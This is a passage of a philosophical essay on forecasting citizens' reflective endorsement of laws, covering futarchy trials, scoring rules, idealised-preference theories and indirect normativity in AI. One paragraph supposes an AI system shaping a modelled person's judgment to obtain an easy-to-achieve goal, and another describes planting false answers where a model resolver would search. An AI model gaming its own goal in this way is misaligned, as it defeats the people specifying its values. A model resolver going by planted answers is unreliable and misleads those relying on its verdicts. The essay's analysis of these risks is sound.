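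A better arrangement is to fix the procedure for each bet and let voters change it for later ones. Hanson already requires the measuring agencies to keep publishing scores under old definitions as long as bets on them remain. A trader who buys in 2026 would be paid under the 2026 procedure even if voters replaced it in 2028. She wouldn't need to forecast the replacement, and voters could still correct their mistakes. The country would have to keep running some panels under procedures voters no longer believed in, and a law passed under the old procedure would stand until someone proposed repealing it under the new one.

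This still leaves the first choice of procedure to people who haven't reflected on it in any approved way. The legislature could ask which procedure Danes would endorse after careful reflection, but it would need a procedure to find that out too. The most it can do is make its first choice easy to revise.

A footnote in Hanson's paper describes a way for markets to help choose the welfare measure, and credits Peter McCluskey with the general approach. Representatives draw up a large set of hypothetical choices between national outcomes, and juries or the legislature later decide a random few of them. Anyone may propose a welfare measure. The official measure is the one that traders expect to make the fewest errors on those choices.

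This is a random audit applied to values. Nobody has to predict an endless series of definitions, because people make the judgments that settle the bets. But the markets would now select the measure, leaving the public to choose and judge the test cases. If juries judged the cases on a quick reaction, traders would favour measures that predict quick reactions, so the juries would need their two weeks too.

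### Sacred goals and drifting values

Hanson's recent writing gives another reason to worry about what later voters will want. He thinks modern culture is drifting in a direction that could collapse civilisation. His post *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* proposes that a large polity give perhaps 30% of the weight in its measure to a long-term sacred goal that a collapse would prevent, measured, for example, by the date when a million people live in space. The rest would go to ordinary goals such as peace, income, respect and leisure. He expects people to abandon an ordinary goal if it demands large sacrifices, but thinks they might suffer proudly for a sacred one. In *Futarchy Futurism*, he imagines a government covering much of the world adopting such goals, while public debate turns from facts to which outcomes people want.

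It is much easier to verify that a million people are in space than to verify a considered opinion, and no campaign can bring the date forward by persuading a panel. But voters might not have chosen this goal for its own sake. Hanson suggests that early test markets could show which goal, at what weight, gives the best chance of preventing collapse. This respects the division of labour between voters and traders if voters want to avoid collapse and regard space settlement as a means. If people learned during two weeks of study that traders had picked their sacred goal for its side effects, they might still want to avoid collapse but lose their reverence for space.

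Hanson doubts that futarchy could change a culture in the right direction, since even the best experts have little idea how policy could do so. He wants companies to practise first, with markets that link measures of a firm's culture to its policies and its share price. A company can use its share price to tell whether a change in culture was an improvement. A country has no comparable measure of whether its values have drifted or matured. A forecast of what its citizens will later endorse can't serve as one, because drift would also change what they endorse.

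### What the trials have measured

Most of the real trials have taken place in cryptocurrency organisations, although The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) also mentions a secretive Indian health agency. None of the trials described here used considered endorsement as its measure.

Optimism, which governs a network of linked blockchains, ran its trial in the spring of 2025. The measure was growth in *total value locked*, the dollar value of the cryptocurrency users have deposited in a project. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades on 22 projects, after the organisers filtered out 4,122 suspected bots. They traded with play money, though the best could win real tokens. The five projects with the highest forecasts each received 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. A Grants Council picked its own five from the same list.

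The two methods agreed on two projects. Over 84 days, deposits in the market's five projects grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five. Most of the difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection. The market's forecasts were poor. Its forecasts for its five winners add up to about $239 million, but the actual gain was about $31 million, according to one reply to the findings. Deposits in the favourite, Rocket Pool, were forecast to grow by $59 million but stayed at zero.

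Forecasters estimated how much each project would grow if it received a grant. Hanson's rule would have compared this estimate with the project's expected growth without a grant, to find the projects that a grant would help most. In Optimism's version, a project could win because it was already growing. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that the apparent effect of the grants was no longer statistically significant after allowing for each project's earlier growth, though its sample of five funded and 17 unfunded projects was too small to be conclusive.

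The council objected to the measure as well as the method. In *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, it complained that the trial had made it act like a trader, when its job was to evaluate projects' strategies and how well they fitted the wider network. When the council had complained earlier, Optimism replied that the council was free to evaluate the projects in its usual way. But both lists were judged on deposits, so the council would have received no credit for choosing well by its own standards.

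A Uniswap Foundation trial in July 2025 followed Hanson's design more closely. Geer (2025) reports that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 of real money over five days, predicting deposits in four lending services with and without a $100,000 grant. The grant went to Morpho, which had the largest gap between the two forecasts. Its deposits averaged $207 million over the following 30 days, 11.8% above expectations. That supports the forecast for Morpho with the grant, but no one could observe its deposits without the grant, so the gap on which the award was based remains untested.

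MetaDAO, on the Solana blockchain, has the longest record, having used markets to govern itself and other organisations since November 2023. An early count reposted by Coinlive lists 62 decisions across nine organisations. The measure is the price of the organisation's own token. A proposal passes if traders value the token sufficiently more if it passes than if it fails, and Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* puts the required gap in average prices at 3%. According to a founder's account in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*, a man spent $250,000 trying to push through his own offer to buy $50,000 of tokens below the market price, but other traders bet against him and the proposal failed.

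Trading on MetaDAO's proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, when revenue was $2.51 million, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. Revenue then fell by almost 80%, to $556,000, in the first quarter of 2026, according to Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*. The token still rose 58% in a month later that year, which Blockworks Research attributes more to new exchange listings than to MetaDAO's income. MetaDAO's filing describes all decisions as made by futarchy, but Blockworks Research notes that any three of six keyholders can cancel or remove a proposal. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that reviewers of some kind are necessary when token prices decide, though one reply disputes this.

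A token price is a reasonable measure for people who hold the token to make money, but it leaves out anyone else the decision affects. When Hanson asked whether Microsoft would work better as a democracy, Andrew Gelman supposed that it might help to let employees and customers vote for representatives with some say (*Questions about Futarchy*, 2005). A price also can't reflect holders' preferences on questions that don't affect the token's value. Blockworks gives the example of whether an organisation should change its mascot from Uncle Sam to Lee Kuan Yew. Another example would be whether it should serve pork at its conferences.

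A trial on Filecoin seems to be the closest anyone has come to betting on a later collective judgment. Filecoin is a data-storage network that rewards useful projects after they have done their work. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes markets on which projects would end up among the top or bottom 10% by funding. The final allocation of money settled the bets, and traders were noticeably more active in the market on the top projects. They were predicting a decision about what deserved reward, which is closer to endorsement than a token price. To test futarchy with reflective endorsement, Filecoin would have to put the people who allocate the money through a fixed deliberation first, and let the forecasts decide which projects to fund.

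## Whose later judgment should settle the forecast?

A ministry that asks for a forecast of considered judgment has to specify whose judgment will settle it. So far a forecaster has given a probability of 0.7 that Jens would approve of the pig law after two weeks of structured discussion. Suppose she gives a probability of only 0.4 that he would approve if the ministry simply asked him again in ten years, because he plans to move to a farming district and she expects him to pick up his neighbours' views. She gives a probability of 0.55 that a randomly chosen member of a panel of people like him would approve.

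| Resolver | Her best report | Expected Brier penalty for it | Expected penalty if she reports 0.70 anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jens after two weeks of discussion | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| A member of a panel of people like him | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Jens in ten years | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The Brier score is strictly proper in every row, so incentives give no reason to prefer one resolver to another. The ministry also shouldn't pick the resolver with the lowest expected penalty, because a forecaster could score perfectly with a resolver who approves of every law.

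### Jens in ten years

The Jens of 2036 will have paid the higher price for pork and seen what happened to the farms. He is also a real person whom the ministry can telephone. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein similarly judge "nudges", ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options, by whether people would consider themselves better off afterwards. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) spells this out as a hypothetical test, which assumes that the person has all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to think, and no irrational habits of thought.

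The philosopher L. A. Paul, writing with Sunstein, pointed out that some experiences change what a person values, and the person may then approve only because of that change. In Pettigrew's example, the government nudges a man who prefers to remain childless into adopting. He bonds with the child, as he had predicted, and is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, although the government pushed him towards something he didn't want and relied on the push to make him want it.

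Paul also argues that people can't know what such experiences are like before they have them. That is a serious problem for someone deciding whether to adopt, but less so for a forecaster. Pettigrew's childless man can predict his own change of heart because he has talked to enough parents. The forecaster can likewise talk to people who moved from Copenhagen to farming districts, and her 0.4 may be well calibrated. It is still unclear whether the view she has predicted should count.

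Asking people both before and after may not solve the problem, because the two answers can conflict. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would think the book a failure and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards won't change and she will wish she had, so neither choice has her approval both before and after. Krister Bykvist had earlier given a related example about someone considering marriage.

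A second case of Pettigrew's is closer to the ministry's problem. Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to, but knows that once he retires he'll prefer to leave the money to his children. A forecaster predicting his judgment in retirement should say that he will disapprove, while one predicting his present judgment after a fortnight's thought should probably say that he will approve. Letting Fernando's preference decide between these judgments doesn't help, because, as *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* observes, we would still have to decide which of his preferences to use.

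Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. This is more attractive than letting one of them decide alone. But he devotes the whole second part of his book to how to set the weights, and the ministry would have to settle that before it could score anyone.

### A fully informed Jens

A desire often seems to improve when the person who has it learns more. In an example from Loeb (1995), someone wants to see a man hanged, then discovers that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. Many philosophers have therefore looked to the person as they would be if they knew everything relevant.

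Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gives the best-known version. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and never reasons badly about means and ends. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place.

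The question has to be about Lonnie, because the two men have different needs. A post co-written by the LessWrong user crazy88 gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. His fully informed self already knows, so he has no wish to look it up. Similarly, after two weeks with photographs of sow stalls, Jens may have lost his taste for pork and so no longer mind what it costs. The ministry should ask him what he would advise the Jens who still eats it. Railton concedes that giving people information may change the interests one hopes to measure.

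In 1994, David Sobel questioned whether anyone can be fully informed in the required sense. He raised four objections, which crazy88 and a co-author summarise. The first is that a person changes over time, so there is a fully informed Jens for every age, and they may disagree. The next two rest on the assumptions that some lives have to be lived to be understood, and that living one can spoil a person's ability to judge another. An ideal Jens would then have to live as a farmer who loses his herd, forget it, live as a vegetarian, forget that, and finally remember everything at once. The second objection is that remembering the farmer's life alongside all the others might be quite unlike living it, and the third is that the process might drive him mad. The fourth is that, even if he stayed sane, he might find the ordinary Jens so limited by comparison that he would conclude that Jens was better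 off dead.

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues against the hope of a "birds-eye" view of all one's possible lives. According to a review by Norlin (1995), she argues that someone able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness would be too changeable to have a stable character that could prefer either. She also argues that a person may not care what her ideal adviser wants. For example, an adviser must feel for a tactless woman's friends to understand how she hurts them, but the woman may lack that sympathy and find the advice irrelevant.

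Both arguments have reasonable replies. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He adds that neither argument affects a more modest theory, on which a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew all that she is capable of knowing. The main reply in *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's paper, is that an adviser needn't be infallible. One participant suggests that if informed selves disagree about which of two lives to recommend, the lives may be incomparable. Railton himself allows that several options might be equally good for someone.

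These replies may successfully defend the theory, but they don't give the ministry a way to resolve the forecast. Nobody can interview a fully informed Jens, and *Good advice and rational action* (2000) objects that people have no access to what their fully rational selves would advise. If several informed versions of Jens would disagree, a forecaster asked about "the" informed Jens has no single probability to report. Norlin's modest version is much more practical, and a good two-week deliberation comes fairly close to it.

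The choice of judge would matter less if fully rational people's desires converged, and Michael Smith said in *The Moral Problem* that we have reason for some confidence that they would. If he is right, Jens, his neighbours and his grandchildren would all give the same answer under ideal conditions, and the ministry could choose whichever judge was easiest to bring close to those conditions. But Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith never adequately justified this confidence. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, says that the book was wrong about what makes basic desires open to criticism, and proposes a different account.

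### Which changes of mind should count?

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts a thought experiment by Richard Arneson, in which someone devoted to her husband, her friends, philosophy and mountain biking can take a pill that instantly replaces all her desires. She may be entirely content afterwards, but few people would take that as proof that she should have swallowed the pill. For a similar reason, Jens's verdict would carry little weight if he approved of the law after a slick campaign, or rejected it during a depression in which nothing seemed worth doing.

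A fair test for excluding such verdicts has to examine how the person changed, without rejecting him for reaching the wrong conclusion. Sobel (2009) suggests a starting point in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. He thinks we defer to informed desires because they respond to an accurate understanding of what an option would be like. Neither the pill nor depression provides that understanding.

The ministry could test this by applying the same influence to a sham law. Suppose a school programme raises approval of the real law from 50% to 75%. Among similar people, the same programme raises approval of a law that costs as much but gives pigs no extra room from 50% to 73%. The programme would have won over almost as many people whatever the law did for pigs, so the rise is little evidence in the law's favour. A depressed man who rejects both laws fails the same test, as would someone who had merely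 got used to whichever law was in force.

The test also gives a plausible result in the hardest of Pettigrew's cases. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She will love whichever child she has and be glad she didn't have a different one. Since she would be glad after either choice, her later gladness is no reason to conceive now. But the test may be too strict, since many people would say that attachments of this kind are part of what makes a life good, even though similar ones would have formed in other circumstances.

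Another check is to vary the order of events. Railton suggests that we might predict a fully informed person's desires by adding a little information at a time, but admits that this works only if the order makes no difference, which he calls a big "if". The ministry can test this by showing some people the stalls first and others the wounds that sows inflict on one another first. If the order decides the verdict, the result after two weeks reflects the schedule rather than people's considered judgment.

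The philosopher L. W. Sumner asks whether people would keep their values after learning where they came from. The ministry could show Jens the meat companies' campaign plan and ask him again. This would catch many ordinary cases of manipulation, although the woman who took Arneson's pill might learn what it did to her and not mind. Jens could instead say in advance which influences he is willing to undergo. Pettigrew's Giang values only seriousness but would like to become a little more frivolous, and he knows that spending time with his friend Gail would have that effect. He consents to this change. But Jens could use the same right to refuse to visit a pig farm, even though the visit might correct him.

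In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) proposes a condition that gives neither the informed nor the uninformed self an outright veto. He imagines an informed self who converts to a religion that his information permits but doesn't require, and who wants his uninformed self to follow. Shemmer would count the advice only if the person could in principle reasonably accept it, meaning that somebody he has good reason to trust could see the justification. A panel member who changed her mind could write down why, and the ministry could ask advisers whom other members had named beforehand whether her reasons hold up.

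None of these tests is free of values. The sham law works only if we agree that room for pigs matters. Pettigrew makes the same point about removing irrational habits of thought. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200, but cares much less about his retirement than about the present. Whether he would welcome a nudge towards £200 once his irrational habits were removed depends on whether that attitude counts as one of them, and theorists disagree. The ministry can at least write its rules before anyone knows the verdicts, and ask reviewers to apply them to accounts that omit which way each person's opinion changed. Sobel notes that researchers can run an ice-cream tasting double-blind, so that even its designer can't steer it towards a favourite flavour.

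### Asking other people

A panel is easier to organise than a ten-year wait, and one member's bad week affects the result less. But it may answer a different question. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that we should judge a person's life by standards that aren't alien to his own ends. If the ministry wants to know what Jens would endorse, his neighbours' verdicts are only evidence of that. But he has no better claim than they do to decide whether the ministry should pass a law that binds everybody.

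The ministry also has to say how a panel gives its answer. Suppose the forecaster knows that 55% of people like Jens would approve, and that panel members would decide independently.

| What settles the question | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| One member drawn at random | 55% |
| A majority of 31 members | about 71% |
| A majority of 101 members | about 84% |

The public is equally divided in all three rows. A minister who reads "84%" might think the law is far more popular than it is, so a forecast of the share who approve would be more useful to him.

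Later generations may know facts about pigs that nobody knows now, and they will have no career or reputation that depends on today's argument. But having to wait for them is a drawback, and the objection to Jens's later self applies to them more strongly. Pettigrew mentions evidence that emigrants tend to take on some of the values of their new country, and children take on far more from the country that raises them. Our choices also affect who will exist. If the law closes farms and families move away, different couples will meet and have different children. Those children may be glad of the law, as Deborah is glad of her child, because without the law they would not have been born.

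### A language model as judge

A language model could give its verdict within minutes, and models already resolve factual questions well. Bosse and colleagues had three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro resolve 1,499 questions, with an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 breaking ties. Of the 100 questions that an expert checked, the system answered two incorrectly and failed to annul two others that were flawed.

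Agreement among models may not amount to a second opinion, because copies of one model can share a bias that voting among them will not reveal. The two Gemini copies with identical instructions disagreed on 70 questions, and each disagreed with the third copy, which had different instructions, on 100 or more. Yet the Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions on their own. All five annulments came from the Opus tiebreaker, which saw only disputed cases.

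A model's claim about what Jens would conclude after two weeks is harder to check than its reading of a government statistic, because the checker can't look up the answer and has to give Jens the two weeks and then ask him. The simulated Korean panels suggest that the answer could depend heavily on which model the ministry uses, since starting support ranged from 29% to 89% across models. The ministry could have a model settle most questions and compare its verdicts with those of real people on a random few.

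It might then try to correct for the model's error rates with Liu and colleagues' surrogate formula. But the formula fails if forecasters can predict the errors, and any forecaster can run a public model. One who finds that the model answers yes to every question about animal welfare can predict its mistakes as easily as its correct answers. Keeping the model's identity secret would help until somebody guessed it.

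### When the judge has money on the answer

Suppose Jens owns "yes" shares, and the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that he will vote "yes" for profit, whatever he believes. Her best report rises from 0.70 to $0.2\times1+0.8\times0.7=0.76$. She is still honest and the score is still proper, but she is now partly forecasting Jens's greed. No scoring rule can correct this, because his verdict is used as the truth when her forecast is scored.

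The ministry shouldn't exclude everyone the law affects, because being affected is much of what makes a resolver's verdict worth having. Jens, for example, will pay more for his pork. But his shares in the bet give him a reason to say yes that has nothing to do with pigs or pork, so the ministry should forbid resolvers to trade, and for the ten-year question it would have to enforce that ban for ten years. Other stakes are harder to forbid. Jens may know that his sister has bet on "no", or he may have argued for the law so publicly that he'd be embarrassed to change his mind.

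Outsiders can try to buy the verdict. A trader with 10,000 "yes" shares, each paying a dollar if Jens approves, gains 3,000 dollars on average by raising the chance of his approval from 0.7 to 1, so she could offer him a large bribe. If the ministry instead draws one person from a pool of 500 after trading closes, and each has a 0.55 chance of approving, winning over a single member in advance is worth only $0.45\times10{,}000/500=9$ dollars to her. The ministry would then need to keep the chosen person's name secret until the verdict. A late draw doesn't protect against persuasion that reaches the whole pool, such as a film that all 500 people watch.

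A trader can't bribe a model, but might get it to accept a false answer by publishing that answer where the model would look. Bosse and colleagues found that the Gemini agents tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the question's rules allowed the source. The company that runs the model may also have an interest in the result, particularly if the question concerns its own products.

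### Using more than one resolver

The ministry could divide the authority among the three resolvers in the first table. It does better to ask for a forecast for each resolver and score it against that resolver's judgment than to ask for a single forecast and draw the resolver by lot. If each resolver is equally likely to be drawn, the forecaster's best single report is $(0.70+0.55+0.40)/3=0.55$. She would also report 0.55 if she gave every resolver a 0.55 chance of approving, so the ministry couldn't tell whether she expected Jens to change his mind over the years.

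Even three separate forecasts leave out how the verdicts go together. If Jens has a 0.7 chance of approving after two weeks and a 0.4 chance in ten years, the chance that his two answers differ could be anything from 30% to 90%. The ministry can ask for the probability of each combination:

| | Approves in ten years | Disapproves in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Approves after two weeks | 0.35 | 0.35 |
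| Disapproves after two weeks | 0.05 | 0.25 |

This forecast gives a 40% chance that the two verdicts conflict. If the ministry collects both answers from Jens, a proper score for the four possible outcomes gives her the best expected score when she reports her true probabilities. But because he will have spent two weeks studying pigs, his view in 2036 may differ from the one he'd have held if the ministry had only telephoned him. Collecting the two answers from different people would avoid this, but then nobody could score the combinations.

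The ministry still has to act on the result. crazy88 and a co-author propose simulating one person's possible selves, from different starting ages and along different paths, and having them vote and trade with one another as a parliament. This answers Sobel's complaint about conflicting voices, and it avoids the amnesia because no member has to live more than one life. They admit that if most of the possible lives would drive a person insane, a parliament chosen at random might produce "a vote by the mad". Somebody has to choose the members, much as Pettigrew has to set his weights.

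Separate forecasts do show how much depends on that decision. If the ministry gives a weight $w$ to Jens's judgment after two weeks and the rest to his judgment in ten years, the combined figure is $0.7w+0.4(1-w)$, which is above one half whenever $w$ is more than a third. People who disagree about the weight can still agree to go ahead if they all give the two-week judgment more than a third. If they can't agree on that, the ministry might pass the law for five years and ask again, although the people it asks will by then have lived under it.

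## Does the settling procedure define reflective endorsement or measure it?

Suppose the ministry has decided who will judge, and 65 of 100 Danes approve of the pig law after two weeks of discussion. A critic who has studied the speakers claims that only 50 would have approved with a fairer line-up. Whether he has found an error depends on whether the procedure defines reflective endorsement or measures it. On the *definition view*, what Danes endorse on reflection is whatever the chosen procedure produces, so the figure of 65 can't be wrong. On the *measurement view*, Danes already have a considered opinion, which the panel is meant to detect but can miss.

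John Rawls drew a similar distinction in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His example of *imperfect procedural justice* is a criminal trial. The court should convict the defendant only if he committed the crime, so the right verdict doesn't depend on the trial, and even a well-run trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. His example of *pure procedural justice* is gambling. If people freely make a series of fair bets, the result is fair however the money ends up, because there is no other standard for who should have it.

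Someone who holds the definition view treats the panel like the bets. She can still reject a verdict if the procedure was run improperly, just as a loaded die spoils a bet. For example, if the ministry promised balanced speakers and then invited four supporters of the law and one opponent, it didn't run the procedure it had chosen. On the measurement view, the critic could object even if the ministry had followed all its rules.

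Rawls also requires that people actually make the bets, which is awkward for forecasting. Nobody owes money on a fair bet that he would have lost but never made. If panels work the same way, a ministry that audits 2% of its questions has no authoritative verdicts on the other 98%, even if its forecasts are excellent. A defender of the definition view can reply that hypothetical verdicts count too, but she then has to decide what to conclude about Jens if he would approve in seven out of ten runs of the procedure.

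Plato's *Euthyphro* contains an older version of the question. Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. The gods could love the same things either way. Similarly, people who hold the two views could accept all the same verdicts and disagree only about what makes them correct, so forecasters' scores can't show who is right.

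### Paying a forecaster to learn the slant

A forecaster who knows that the procedure yields 65% approval must report 65% to score well, even if unslanted reflection would yield 50%. Better pay can make this worse by making it worth her time to learn how the procedure is slanted. Suppose she expects the speakers to shift the result by 15 points but doesn't know which way, so she starts at 50%. The ministry audits 2% of its questions. Finding out the direction would take 2 dollars' worth of her time and reduce her expected Brier penalty on an audited question from 0.25 to 0.2275.

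| Dollars per Brier point | Value to her of learning the slant | Her report | Distance from the panel's 65% | Distance from the unslanted 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,111 | $0.50 | 50% | 15 points | 0 |
| 5,000 | $2.25 | 65% | 0 | 15 points |

The extra money bought a more accurate figure if the settling procedure defines reflective endorsement, but if the procedure only measures it, the ministry paid to replace the right figure with a biased one. The ministry was lucky to start with the right figure, but higher pay will always direct her effort towards whatever moves the panel, including the speakers' tricks.

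The forecaster is being honest when she reports 65%, because the question asks what the named procedure will produce. The minister would be mistaken if he read her answer as a forecast of what Danes would think after hearing both sides fairly. He could ask her for a second forecast about unslanted reflection, but he would have no verdict to score it against.

### Yudkowsky's volition and Christiano's formula

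Writers on *indirect normativity* in AI have faced the same choice. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines the term as specifying an AI system's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. This is what Yudkowsky calls Fred's *volition*. Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent system work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The system would act where these extrapolated wishes agree.

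A harder example is Fred's plan to kill Steve. Fred says that he wants to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by the plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. This is appealing, but somebody has to decide to reduce Fred's hatred and keep his principles, rather than keep the hatred and weaken the principles, which goes beyond giving him a missing fact.

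Yudkowsky's proposal combines the two views. It defines what is right by extrapolated volition, but treats any particular program as a fallible way of finding out what someone's volition is. Yudkowsky says that he can only take the answer he would give after all this growth and "call it the right answer", and Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* likewise identifies what is right for a person with her extrapolated volition. But he also warns that a program said to extrapolate Fred's volition might actually model him as a potted plant and decode his waving leaves. Arbital similarly advises designers to suspect their method if it finds no agreement even on not wanting to be killed by a paperclip-making machine.

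*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tries to specify the whole target precisely. According to *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, the proposal places a mathematical model of one person's brain in a specified environment to think, and the modelled person's final output is the goal. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts it more briefly: the utility of a possible world is how good I would judge it after idealised reflection. Nobody could carry out the full calculation, so an AI system would have to estimate its result, much as a forecaster estimates Jens's verdict. Christiano did not think this adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he knew of no earlier goal that was both precise and not obviously terrible.

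The drawback of this precision is that any flaw in the modelled person's thinking becomes part of the goal. In *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, the defender of a rival theory objects that Christiano simulates the whole person, including the biases and status games that distort people's moral views. Under the rival theory, only reasoning that the person's own standards endorse would count. This is a measurement view, but it doesn't require moral facts independent of people. Jens's own standards may imply a verdict on the pig law, and two weeks of slick speeches could lead him to a different one.

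A participant in the discussion *formalizing value extrapolation* raises a different worry, that the AI system might influence what the hypothetical person outputs and so get a goal that is easy to achieve. The system couldn't send him a message, but he might work out how it would behave and take that into account. This would resemble the case of the forecaster who made Jens easier to predict, except that the answer the system influenced would be correct by definition.

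### Many procedures and no neutral way to choose

Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* examines the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would favour it after some kind of idealisation. The words "and because" make the same contrast as Socrates' question. Without them, someone could accept the view and still think that well-informed people favour things because they have noticed that those things are good.

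Carlsmith compares humans with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a particular slot in its software. An engineer could make Clippy cleverer and check that the slot still contained the same words. Humans have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, principles and habits that the idealising procedure is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. So nobody can test a procedure by checking that it left Jens's real values unchanged.

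In one of Carlsmith's examples, a novel that contains no falsehoods regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If she reads it, she will see her conversion as an insight, but now it looks to her like brainwashing. She can predict her reaction accurately, but that doesn't tell her whether she should read the book as part of her reflection. Trying the same influence on a sham law can detect persuasion that works regardless of content, but it wouldn't help here because the novel's content is what persuades people.

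Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure. One is to find a procedure that is best whatever the person's attitudes, such as giving them full information. But Jens might reach different conclusions if he learned the facts in a different order, and facts about pigs don't determine how much weight he should give their space against the price of pork. Another is to use the methods of reasoning that work in fields where we can check the answers. Simple theories often do well in physics, for example, so we might prefer simple theories in ethics. Carlsmith asks why we should if simplicity matters in physics only because the truth there is often simple and if ethics has no independent truth to match.

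Alternatively, Jens could choose his own procedure. But he may be as torn about procedures as he is about pigs, and he might pick one that protects his prejudices from new evidence. It's also unclear why his wishes about how to reflect should overrule his wishes about farms.

The last option is to ask which procedure he would choose after reflecting, but that reflection needs a procedure too. We could look for a procedure that people endorse after going through it, but too many would qualify. If 80% of people who only hear talks say afterwards that a farm visit would have been manipulative, and 80% of those who visit a farm say that nobody should judge without seeing one, both procedures pass. Carlsmith concludes that "self-ratification is too cheap," because a skilled brainwasher could get the same endorsement from his victims.

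These arguments are strong objections to the idea that there must be one correct procedure, but weaker objections to a ministry's search for a better guide than today's opinion polls. Carlsmith says his problem isn't how to find a process that you would be happy to defer to over your present self. He thinks people can treat their hypothetical selves as advisers, but must decide for themselves which ones to trust. On this view, Jens can accept a forecast that he would approve of the law after two weeks and still ask whether those two weeks would have been good for his judgment.

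### How realists and constructivists reply

A realist, who thinks there are moral facts independent of what anyone would endorse, can answer that the best procedure is the one that best leads people to those facts. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Enoch's comparison with telling the time, where the ideal judge is the person whose judgments track what time it is. Information and calm could likewise matter in ethics because they help people's judgments track the moral facts. This gives a clear motive for idealising people's opinions, but the ministry can't check a panel's judgment on sow stalls the way it can check a watch against other clocks. A realist also has to allow that Jens could reflect carefully and still reach the wrong answer, in which case a perfect forecast of what he would endorse would give the wrong moral answer.

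Constructivists deny that a moral answer exists before the right procedure produces it, but they don't accept every procedure. Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own wealth, talents or religion, and regarded whatever they agreed on as just. He defended this arrangement as fair to free and equal people. He also compared its results with firm convictions, such as that slavery is unjust, and was willing to adjust the arrangement if the two conflicted.

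The ministry could follow this approach by drawing panel members by lot and giving both sides equal time. It can defend these rules without knowing what the panel will conclude. If four of the five speakers supported the law, a constructivist can reject the 65% result as unfair without claiming that 50% is the correct figure. But more than one procedure will usually be fair. Reasonable people may disagree about whether a meat company's spokesman should have as much time as a vet, and panels might reach 50% under one fair arrangement and 58% under another.

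### Settling only what many procedures agree on

The ministry could avoid choosing one procedure by listing several reasonable ones and treating a question as settled only if they all give the same majority. Here are some invented results:

| Share who approve | Talks only | Talks and a farm visit | Three months of evening meetings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief for piglets before castration | 93% | 96% | 91% | Endorsed |
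| The pig space law | 55% | 65% | 47% | Unsettled |
| Dropping all farm inspections | 8% | 5% | 9% | Rejected |

Carlsmith finds something like this plausible. His possible idealised selves might disagree about a lot, but hardly any of them would devote their lives to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* similarly describes superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species and acting on what has the most coherent support among them.

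Forecasters could predict the approval rate under each procedure separately. For each audited question, the ministry would draw one procedure at random, run it, and score only the forecast for that procedure. Honest reporting would remain optimal, and each audited question would need one panel instead of three. The ministry could then see from the forecasts that the space law is likely to remain unsettled.

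Deciding which procedures to include is difficult. Adding a procedure can only reduce the number of settled questions, so a lobby that gets one eccentric procedure onto the list can block almost anything. But if the ministry lists only procedures that share a flaw, their agreement may reflect that flaw.

Somebody also has to decide what happens to unsettled questions. Arbital recommends that an AI system leave them alone, as it would leave people to choose their own pizza toppings. This is harmless with pizza, but leaving an unsettled space law alone keeps the pigs in the smaller pens. Yudkowsky suggested requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. That makes sense as a precaution against drastic changes, but supporters of the space law could equally say that the law prevents the harm small pens do.

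### Leaving the definition open to revision

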